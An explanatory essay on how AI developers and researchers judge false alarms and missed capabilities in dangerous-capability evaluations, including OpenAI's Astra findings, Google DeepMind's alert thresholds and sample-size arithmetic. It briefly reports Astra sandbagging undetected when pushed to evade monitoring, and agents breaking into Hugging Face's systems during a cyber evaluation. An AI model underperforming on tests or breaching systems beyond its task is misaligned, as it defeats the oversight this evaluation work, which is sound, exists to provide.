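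Anthropic's policy had required stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 when there was similar doubt. OpenAI has no such general rule. Its framework has it start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, but the group decides how to handle a doubtful result. The word "chosen" is therefore accurate, and a different panel could have asked for more studies instead.

If ChatGPT agent could not in fact help a novice in this way, some of its safeguards were unnecessary. OpenAI had said only that it would treat the model as High, so an outsider who counted that label as a false positive would be mistaking a precaution for a finding. Anyone calculating the precision of OpenAI's alarms from its published designations would first have to separate the two.

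### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks that exploit them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity but judged them to be below Critical. The strongest, Sol, could find flaws and build parts of attacks, but in testing it could not carry out a complete attack by itself.

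The next model, Astra, was harder to clear. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A finding that Astra was Critical could have been more disruptive, because OpenAI's rule is to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

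*Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI then rechecked the alarm. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the solutions might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

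In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. On a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The unreported flaws are the best evidence against a false alarm, since Astra couldn't have memorised published solutions to them. Deciding whether Astra met the threshold still took some judgement, because the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems and the examples OpenAI described come from browser software and an operating system.

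OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after deciding that its new safeguards were sufficient. It had delayed parts of the development and release, partly to strengthen those safeguards and partly because its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an earlier cyber evaluation. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in response to the break-in. It warned that the extra checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. If the Critical finding was wrong, those disruptions are the result of a false positive.

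OpenAI made its latest designations on November 17, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's determination that both models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model rated High in AI self-improvement that OpenAI has released to the public. In biology, the company had moved from treating a model as High to determining that it meets the High threshold.

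| Decision | OpenAI's wording | If the model's true level is different |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, all categories | They "do not reach" High | Missed capability |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, biology | "Treat" as High | If it is below High, an unneeded precaution |
| Astra in August 2026, cybersecurity | "Cannot rule out" Critical | If it is below Critical, a doubt that proved unfounded |
| Astra in September 2026, cybersecurity | "Meets" Critical | False alarm |
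| GPT-6.2 models, biology | "Meet" High | False alarm if below High, missed capability if at Critical |

The last row shows that a correct alarm at one threshold doesn't rule out a false negative at the next. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biological tests for High and Critical, and OpenAI did not place either model at Critical in biology. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that they belong at Critical, but he isn't sure. One of his worries is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

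The worry has some basis in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that the earlier Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. That shows the model can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested several versions of the newer model, including one without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is somewhat reassuring, as it found mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change". An outside test can expose faults in OpenAI's own tests, but if a model held back on both, their errors would not be independent and their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

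In 2025, OpenAI planned for sandbagging, in which a model holds back during a test. Its framework calls for an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's capability based on results in which it was not holding back. The second option requires evaluators to know which results those are.

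## Google DeepMind: alarms set to go off early

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, sets its alarms to go off while a model is still below the threshold for a dangerous capability. OpenAI's indicative thresholds, by contrast, mark scores at which a model may already have reached a real threshold. Earlier alarms leave more time to prepare, but many will go off for models that are not yet dangerous, and people can reasonably disagree about whether those alarms are false positives.

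### The critical level and the alert below it

Google DeepMind published its first rules in May 2024 and the current ones, version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April 2026. Their main capability threshold is the critical capability level (CCL), the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main routes the company has identified, if nobody added safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the CCL if it helps people with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Other CCLs cover weapons, the manipulation of people's beliefs, and AI research.

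The company also sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each CCL. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The main evidence comes from early warning evaluations, which test particular routes to harm, but expert judgement can count too.

After an alert, experts assess how close the model is to the CCL and how much risk it poses, and the company draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. But if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan may include "updating the alert threshold". The company may also adjust the threshold, or test more often, if progress is so fast that warnings would come too late.

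An alarm can therefore lead the company to make the next one harder to trigger. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could also replace an oversensitive test, but only with its board's approval. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't specify who must approve a new alert threshold, and it leaves sign-off on the remaining risk to "the appropriate governance function". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the governance section as thin and the framework as still reliant on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Without more disclosure, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a new threshold had corrected an oversensitive alarm or stopped an accurate one from going off.

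Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. An alert only warns that a model may be nearing a CCL, whereas a tracked level is a separate threshold with its own safeguards. A model may therefore need some safeguards even if the company has correctly placed it below the CCL.

The framework uses neither "false positive" nor "false negative". In the first version, a model "passes" the early warning evaluations when it sets off the alarm. Anthropic used the word similarly in its 2023 autonomy tests. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the "pass" condition with "alert threshold", which is clearer because readers are unlikely to mistake an alert for an approval.

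### The Gemini alerts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a cyber alert. The company gave the model 12 hard challenges, each built around a single difficult step in an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The model could run commands and programs and search the web. A model gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success counts as solving it. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts therefore has about a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and about an 87% chance in 200.

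Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. In two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut. Experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted both as solved. Counting them makes a miss a little less likely and a false alarm a little more likely.

The company also tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks, in which a model must break in, explore the network and then exploit a second weakness. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The company concluded that the model was below the CCL but kept its cyber safeguards as a precaution. The result of zero out of 13 is reassuring but not conclusive. If the challenges are a representative sample, a model able to complete a fifth of such attacks would still fail all 13 about 5%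 of the time.

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyberattacks than Gemini 3 Pro, and that it also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

| Model | Domain | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyber | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Weapons | Reached | At first not ruled out, later judged not reached |
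| Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Weapons | Not reached, under revised rules | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber | Reached | Not reached |

### Whether an early alert is a false positive

Gemini 3 Pro's cyber score was above the alert threshold, but the model was below the CCL, so the alert was correct measured against the threshold and a false positive measured against the CCL. The table lists five alerts and no model at a CCL. If the company's scores and judgements are right, the precision of those alerts is 100% against the alert thresholds and 0% against the CCLs.

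An alert is meant to forecast that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment, and neither standard quite fits that purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below the cyber CCL at its full assessment in February 2026, so what the Gemini 3 Pro alert warned of had not happened by then. That doesn't make the warning wrong, just as one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. Judging the alerts as forecasts would require collecting many of them and counting how often a model reached the CCL before the next assessment. The five alerts, four of them in one domain, are too few for this.

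An alert also does not mean that a model has reached the CCL, and Google DeepMind never announced that Gemini 3 Pro had done so. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came closer to a false alarm in the weapons domain, because the company at first could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. In such cases, the company's rule is to disclose the uncertainty and add safeguards accordingly. Any safeguards that later proved unnecessary were therefore a precaution, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.

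The weapons alert also shows how revising a threshold makes false positives and false negatives harder to count. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a multiple-choice test about cloning DNA, and about equally well on one about virology laboratory problems, yet it did not set off the alert. Google DeepMind explained that its updated framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. Multiple-choice scores are only weak evidence of that harm, and the company also relied on expert probing and longer questions. Still, the new threshold may partly explain why there was no alert. If the old threshold was too low, the revision removed an oversensitive alarm, but if it was right, Gemini 3 Pro should have set off an alert.

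### How much margin an alarm needs

The less often a company tests, the earlier its alarm needs to go off. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and wanted the alarm to go off at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the alarm, and the next model tested has nearly four times that amount of effective compute. That model sets off the alarm, and Anthropic can still increase effective compute about one and a half times before reaching the danger level.

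In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training on a finished model. In the worst case, a model would use up almost all of a sixfold buffer between tests, so the company would have needed a larger one. Version 3.1 of its framework gives no figure for the buffer or the interval between tests.

A buffer measured in compute also gives less warning when progress speeds up. A sixfold buffer lasts about nine months if effective compute grows tenfold in a year, but less than five months if it grows a hundredfold.

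Setting the buffer is hard because, before anyone has built the dangerous model, an evaluator has to know what a model with a sixth of its effective compute can do.

### Whether weaker abilities come first

Early warning depends on the assumption that weaker forms of a dangerous ability, or its component skills, appear first and that tests can find them. Google DeepMind relies heavily on this assumption. If a model doesn't reach an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL. A missed alert could therefore give false reassurance about models that haven't been developed yet.

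In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave a reason to doubt the assumption. They collected tasks on which smaller models did hardly better than chance and larger ones did much better, and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring. If a task earns credit only when every part is right, steady improvement on the parts doesn't show in the score until late.

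Google DeepMind's two sets of cyber challenges illustrate the reply. Suppose an attack has five stages and the model must succeed at all of them. If it has a 50% chance at each stage, independent of the others, it completes the attack 3% of the time. At 90% per stage, it succeeds 59% of the time. An evaluator who measures only complete attacks will see almost no successes and then a sudden jump, but testing single steps would show the improvement earlier. This supports basing the alert on the 12 single-step challenges. It also means Gemini 3 Pro's zero on the 13 full attacks doesn't show how close the model was to completing one.

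The reply doesn't cover abilities that emerge without further training. For example, a buffer based on training compute would not have accounted for the improvement when added software made GPT-4 good at Minecraft. Google DeepMind tries to test models with the kinds of software that people are likely to build for them, but it acknowledges that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than its own evaluators.

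Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research, since it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder at that than Google itself. It therefore also looks at how much its models speed up its own work. One of its two CCLs in this domain requires that a model "has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. The company can confirm this only after the acceleration has happened, which makes an early warning especially valuable. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did not set off the alert, even though it averaged 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks where a human-written solution scores 1. Such tasks are a narrow part of a researcher's job, so the score doesn't prove that the alert was set too high. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. This finding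 would be expected shortly before a substantial acceleration, but also if automation were about to stall.

### Where to set the alarm

How early an alarm should go off depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of a missed capability and A the cost of a false alarm. A company that raises the alarm expects to lose (1 − p) × A, because the alarm is wasted only if the model is harmless. A company that doesn't raise it expects to lose p × M. Raising the alarm is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which is the case when

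p > A / (A + M).

If a miss costs 99 units and a false alarm costs 1, the company should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%.

Suppose a policy tells evaluators that a false negative is 99 times as bad as a false positive but doesn't define "positive". A reader who takes "positive" to mean dangerous will set A at 1 and M at 99, and raise the alarm when the probability of danger is above 1%. A reader who takes it to mean safe will think the false alarm is the worse error, set A at 99 and M at 1, and raise the alarm only above 99%. They will disagree about every model whose probability of danger is between those two thresholds. If a model is as likely to be dangerous as not, the first reader will raise the alarm and the second will clear the model. Using the first reader's values for A and M, the expected loss is 0.5 for raising the alarm and 49.5 for clearing the model.

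Most readers would probably notice that 99% is an absurd threshold for a safety alarm, but the mistake is harder to spot when the two errors are closer in severity. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the correct threshold is 25% and the reversed one is 75%, which could look like a reasonable demand for strong evidence.

The formula also shows how accurate a test must be before clearing a model should affect a company's decision to add safeguards. In the earlier example of 100 models, the test cleared 83, of which 2 (2.4%) had the dangerous capability. A company with a 1% threshold should therefore add safeguards even to the cleared models. To bring the figure below 1% with the same number of false alarms, the test would have to catch about 92% of the dangerous models, rather than 80%.

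The calculation assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevent only half, acting on the alarm does less good, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. A larger difficulty is estimating p, because a score such as 11 out of 12 doesn't give it directly. Evaluators have to rely on the test's record and what they already know about the model, and tests for new kinds of danger have little record.

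This reasoning supports having two thresholds, because mistakes do different amounts of harm at each stage. An alert may require only a closer look at the model. If a needless look is a tenth as harmful as needless safeguards, and missing an alert is as harmful as missing a capability, the company should look whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%. It can wait for stronger evidence before it delays a release.

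### The case against very early alarms

Setting an alarm to go off earlier produces more false alarms, which use up money and experts' time and cause delays. Google DeepMind considers such drawbacks when recommending how well developers should protect their models' weights. For models at the cyber CCL, it advises against the highest levels of security, partly because of the "costs to innovation" and partly because automated defences could limit the damage from a theft. For models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, it recommends much stronger security despite the drawbacks. This suggests that the right margin also differs between domains.

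People may also learn to ignore alarms that go off often, so a more sensitive alarm can lead to more misses. Suppose a late alarm catches 90% of dangerous models and staff follow up 95% of alarms properly. They then deal with about 86% of the dangerous models. If an earlier alarm catches 99% but goes off so often that staff follow up only 80% of alarms properly, they deal with about 79%.

The Gemini cyber alert meets some of the conditions for this problem, because four models reached it and the company concluded that none of them had reached the CCL. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz complained that the company gave no details of its tests, and he summed up most of its account as "nothing to see here". His complaint is about thin reporting and doesn't show that Google DeepMind staff disregard alerts. The company did extra cyber testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro because earlier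 models had reached the alert threshold.

But the cyber alert has already gone off, so it can't give a new warning. Google DeepMind can no longer use the absence of an alert to clear the models it builds before its next tests, so it has to check each new model against the CCL directly. It could restore some early warning by setting a second alert on the harder challenges, for example one that goes off when a model first completes an attack.

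## Statistical tests that try to show a capability is absent

Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 of Google DeepMind's simulated attacks, but this does not rule out that the model could complete a sizable fraction of such attacks. Ruling out a lower success rate takes more trials. The number needed depends on the success rate that worries the evaluator and on whether the test assumes by default that the model has the capability or that it lacks it.

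In the simplest case, a model makes n independent attempts at a task, each with the same chance p of success. Suppose the evaluator counts the capability as present if p is 1% or more. That threshold is not especially cautious, because an attacker who can recognise a success can keep trying.

### The same trials under two null hypotheses

If the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, meaning that its probability of success per trial, p, is at least 1%, a Type I error is a missed capability. A model with p at exactly 1% fails n times in a row with probability 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. An evaluator who sees no success in 299 trials can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the customary 5% level. If the model succeeds even once in those trials, the evaluator can't reject it. An evaluator who wants to allow for one success needs to plan 473 trials in advance.

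If the null hypothesis is instead that the model is safe, with p below 1%, a Type I error is a false alarm, and the 5% limit does not restrict how often the test misses a dangerous capability. Suppose an evaluator runs 60 trials of a model that truly succeeds 2% of the time. The chance of seeing no successes is about 30% (0.98 to the 60th power). Even two successes would not be enough for an alarm, because a model at 1% produces two or more in 12% of such tests, which is above the 5% limit. The evaluator needs at least three, and the model at 2% falls short of that 88% of the time.

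Sixty straight failures would leave the second evaluator still presuming that the model is safe and the first still presuming that it is dangerous. The results are the same, and a model at 1% would produce them more than half the time. The gap between the two rules remains wide even with 299 trials:

| 299 trials, threshold of 1% | Null: the model is dangerous | Null: the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
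| Type I error, limited to 5% | Missed capability | False alarm |
| Type II error | False alarm | Missed capability |
| Successes at which the evaluator still clears the model | 0 | 0 to 6 |
| Chance of clearing a model that succeeds 2% of the time | 0.2% | 61% |
| Chance of flagging a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time | 78% | 0.1% |

The 5% limit protects the public under the rule in the middle column and the developer under the rule in the last column. The other party faces a higher risk of error in each case. Under the first rule, for example, a developer whose model is at half the threshold will usually fail to get it cleared.

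The two rules also give developers different incentives. If safety is the default, a developer gains by testing less, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time will show no successes in five trials 90% of the time. If danger is the default, five trials can never be enough to clear a model, so the developer has a reason to pay for more. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that in high-risk industries with mature risk management, the burden of proof is already on the developer or manufacturer. Running enough trials is easy when each takes a few minutes of computer time, but much harder when each requires a person to spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

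### Published findings of absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat absence as the claim that needs proof. Their test asks whether k successes in n independent trials are few enough to conclude that p is below a stated safety threshold. They derive exact tests for finite samples, along with power curves, which give the chance that a test of a given size will clear a model whose p is in fact below the threshold. Applying these tools to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The 60-trial example shows how this can happen, because with 95% confidence, 60 failures support the claim that p is below about 4.9% but not the claim that it is below 1%.

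In a sequential test, the evaluator updates the weight of the evidence after every attempt and stops when it reaches either of two limits, one for each verdict. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than a test with a fixed number of trials and the same guarantees. The evaluator must set the limits beforehand. If an evaluator runs 299 trials, sees a success, and starts again with another 299, the chance of wrongly clearing a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

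Testing for more capabilities also raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model on at least one of them. If a model succeeds in 1% of trials on each of ten unrelated capabilities and the evaluator runs 299 trials on each, that chance is about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out two corrections. One, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% chance of a wrong clearance equally among the ten tests. Limiting that chance to 0.5% per test takes 528 trials without a success on each capability.

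Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn against strict use of the same correction because it "can hide real risks". They are right about their own kind of study, which measures how much a model helps people do harm and starts from the assumption that it doesn't help. Dividing the 5% in such a study makes it harder to conclude that the model helps. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start from the opposite assumption, so the correction makes every clearance harder to get. Even then, an evaluator may not need it. If the developer can release the model only after all ten clearances, a model with one dangerous capability has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability, even without the correction. The correction matters when each clearance has its own consequence, such as dropping the safeguards in one domain.

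The laboratory trial with 153 participants, mentioned earlier, started from the assumption of "no help". In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices access to advanced models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference far from significant (P = 0.759).

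Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, but they expected far more people to finish. At the actual completion rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They describe the trial as underpowered and caution against using it to estimate the worst case. The data also contain some signs that the models helped. Participants with the models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

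For the core sequence, the 95% confidence interval on the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the null hypothesis were that the models help, an evaluator could reject the claim that they made success five times as likely, but not the claim that they doubled it. The trial is therefore decent evidence against very large help with these tasks but poor evidence against moderate help. Reporting only "no significant difference" leaves out this distinction.

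Vaccaro and colleagues recommend something close to this reversal. When a study finds no significant effect, they want researchers to run an equivalence test, a method also used to compare generic drugs with the originals, and show that the effect lies within bounds fixed in advance. For dangerous capabilities only the upper bound matters, because a model that makes people worse at building weapons does not add to the danger. They also ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, such as a fivefold improvement. They use "false-negative" for a missed danger and consider it worse than a false alarm, yet they limit the chance of each to 5%. A study that gave priority to avoiding missed dangers might accept a 20% chance of a false alarm to make misses rarer with the same number of participants.

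### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that evaluators can tell a success from a failure. When there are thousands of long answers to mark, they often leave the marking to another language model, called a judge, which makes errors. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a statistical test that accounts for the judge's errors.

The test is meant to certify that a model's failure rate is below a tolerance the user chooses, so the null hypothesis is that the rate is at or above that tolerance. A Type I error is therefore "incorrectly certifying an unreliable model as reliable", and a Type II error is failing to certify a reliable one. These definitions match the middle column of the table. "Failure" here means a bad answer, not a failed attack.

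In this method, people and the judge both label a small set of answers, perhaps 100, to show how often the judge flags bad answers and how often it flags good ones. The judge then labels a much larger set, perhaps 10,000, by itself. If the tolerated failure rate is 25% and the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, a model that fails exactly 25% of the time will appear to fail 30% of the time (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%). The evaluator therefore has to compare the share of answers the judge flags with 30%.

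The evaluator also needs a margin for chance. If 25 of the 100 answers that people labelled were bad, the formula in *Noisy but Valid* lowers the cut-off to about 25%, and the evaluator certifies the model only if the judge flags a smaller share of its answers than that. Nearly all of the margin is needed because 100 labels give only a rough estimate of the judge's error rates. If the evaluator knew those rates exactly, the cut-off would be about 29%, and a larger share of reliable models would be certified.

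In experiments with small models on datasets of toxic and unsafe text, Feng and colleagues kept the Type I error rate at about 5%. If the judge is poor enough, an evaluator would certify more of the reliable models by ignoring its 10,000 extra labels and using only the human labels.

Feng and colleagues define the judge's false positive as a good answer that it flags as bad. Such errors make a model look worse than it is, and reliable models would fail the test if the evaluator didn't correct for them. Many statisticians also call any Type I error a false positive, which here would mean certifying an unreliable model. Using the term for both errors would be confusing because they push the verdict in opposite directions. Feng and colleagues avoid this by using "Type I" and "Type II" for verdicts on models, and true and false positive rates for the judge.

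The method works better for common failures than for rare ones. With the same judge and a tolerance of 1%, a model that fails 1% of the time would appear to fail 10.8% of the time, while a model that never fails would appear to fail 10% of the time. The evaluator could not tell the two models apart, because one hundred human labels are only enough to estimate the judge's false positive rate to within several percentage points. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, as they usually are in tests for catastrophic capabilities.

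### What 520 harmless answers are worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) studies rare harms directly. Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and AdvBench, a widely used test set for this, has 520 prompts. Kaur's null hypothesis is that the risk is acceptable, and the alternative is that it is elevated, which is the reverse of how Feng and colleagues label them.

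Kaur then compares how well each hypothesis predicts the result. Suppose a model with elevated risk gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts, and one with acceptable risk to 0.05%. The riskier model would give no harmful answers to the 520 prompts 59% of the time, and the safer one 77% of the time. Dividing 59% by 77% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, where a ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should then lower their probability of elevated risk from 50% to about 44%.

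The same clean result is much stronger evidence about common harms. If the riskier model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1% and the safer one at 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, and the chance of elevated risk falls from 50% to about 7%. At these rates, even a result with one harmful answer in 520 is evidence for the safer hypothesis, because the riskier model would produce about five on average and the safer one two or three. Kaur uses such results to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether and against companies that claim too much for them.

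Kaur uses "false certification" for a clean result from a model that is in fact dangerous, and calculates how many prompts would keep its probability under 5%:

| True rate of harmful answers | Prompts needed | False certification with 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |

The number is again 299, although Kaur's null hypothesis is that the risk is acceptable. Kaur limits the Type II error rate to 5%, while an evaluator who presumes danger limits the Type I error rate to 5%. Both limit the chance of clearing a model whose risk is 1%, so the arithmetic is the same. The choice of null hypothesis causes problems when an evaluator, out of habit, limits only the Type I error rate.

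Kaur sets the limit by comparing the harm from each mistake. A false negative leads to the release of an unsafe model, and a false positive leads to a needless delay. If a regulator thinks a false negative is 100 times as bad as a false positive, and starts from even odds, a clean result has to bring the likelihood ratio down to 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts when the test has to distinguish a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate, and 92,097 when it has to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

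These numbers also assume that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Benchmark writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Repeated attempts at one task often aren't independent either. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful answers on four of 328 prompts, but the evaluators had sampled five answers to each prompt, and about half of the answers to one of those four were harmful. Kaur points out that readers can use this result to estimate the share of prompts that produce harmful answers, but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is what users would encounter.

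It is more promising to use a procedure that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones more sharply than to add prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign by skilled attackers that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of one ninth, which is as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. But if the attackers would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than that one. A high success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough to make an attack method a good test. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers choose each prompt based on the last answer.

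### Where the tests are thin

An earlier paper, *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), places all dangers on a single scale of severity and gives the test suite a detection rate at each point on it. The evaluator's estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. The chance that the tests fail to detect that a model has crossed a threshold is then e^(−R), where R is the total detection rate between the threshold and the model's true level.

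In one of their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With a constant detection rate of 0.5 per unit, a model that reaches 10 goes undetected about 8% of the time (e to the power −2.5). If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to write harder tests, the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. If the threshold is also in the thinly tested region, the chance exceeds 80%. Adding more easy tests below the threshold would not change any of these figures.

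Bova and colleagues assumed for simplicity that a test can never detect a danger that isn't there. Their model therefore includes missed capabilities but no false alarms, so it can't show how many needless safeguards a more sensitive test suite would lead to. They do mention that a company under deadline pressure may dismiss early warnings as "false positives" and then put its effort into justifying the dismissal. They also found it hard to work out detection rates for real evaluations. The 2026 papers still depend on similar quantities, but they address the narrower question of what an evaluator may conclude after a particular number of failures on a particular kind of task.

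### What more trials cannot repair

All of this arithmetic concerns the success rate under the test's conditions, and changing those conditions can change the rate considerably. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), working mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, varied how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) each model could use on a task. Raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by an average of 12 percentage points, though the gain varied a great deal between models. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. But a test of medical advice showed almost no gain.

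Suppose a model succeeds at an attack 0.2% of the time with a small token limit and 5% of the time with a large one. An evaluator uses the small limit and presumes that the model is dangerous unless the test shows, with a 5% error limit, that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. With 299 trials, the evaluator can clear the model only if it never succeeds, which happens about 55% of the time. With 3,000 trials, the evaluator could tolerate up to 20 successes, would see about six on average, and would almost certainly clear the model. The larger sample makes the evaluator more likely to miss the capability. The finding that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time is correct for the small limit, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who uses the large one.

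Refusals can have the same effect, since Kaur's 520 harmless answers may come from a model that could help but refuses. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for them to analyse. The trial may fairly represent novices with four hours of training in using the models but understate what more practised users could do.

A larger sample also doesn't fix unrepresentative tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers explain that they can't observe whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. The result can depend on which substitute task they choose. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models gave novices about four times the odds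 of answering computer-based biology problems correctly. Hong and colleagues saw no such gain in the laboratory. Recruiting more people to either study would not show which tasks better represent the danger.

Kaur argues mathematically that a clean result puts an upper limit on the rate of harm for the kind of prompt in the test. Without a further assumption, it sets no limit on the rate elsewhere, because the harm may be concentrated in cases that the test almost never samples. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that nobody knows how far protections need to extend beyond a model's test results.

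Evaluators have some remedies, but none involves a larger sample. One is to leave a large margin of safety. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2 as an example of a model so weak that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It argues that developers who rely on a model's inability should show a wide margin, because later improvements in the software around the model are hard to rule out. If a model fails at tasks much easier than the harmful one, the evaluator doesn't need to have elicited its best possible performance. A wide margin becomes harder to show as models improve and start to pass the easier tasks.

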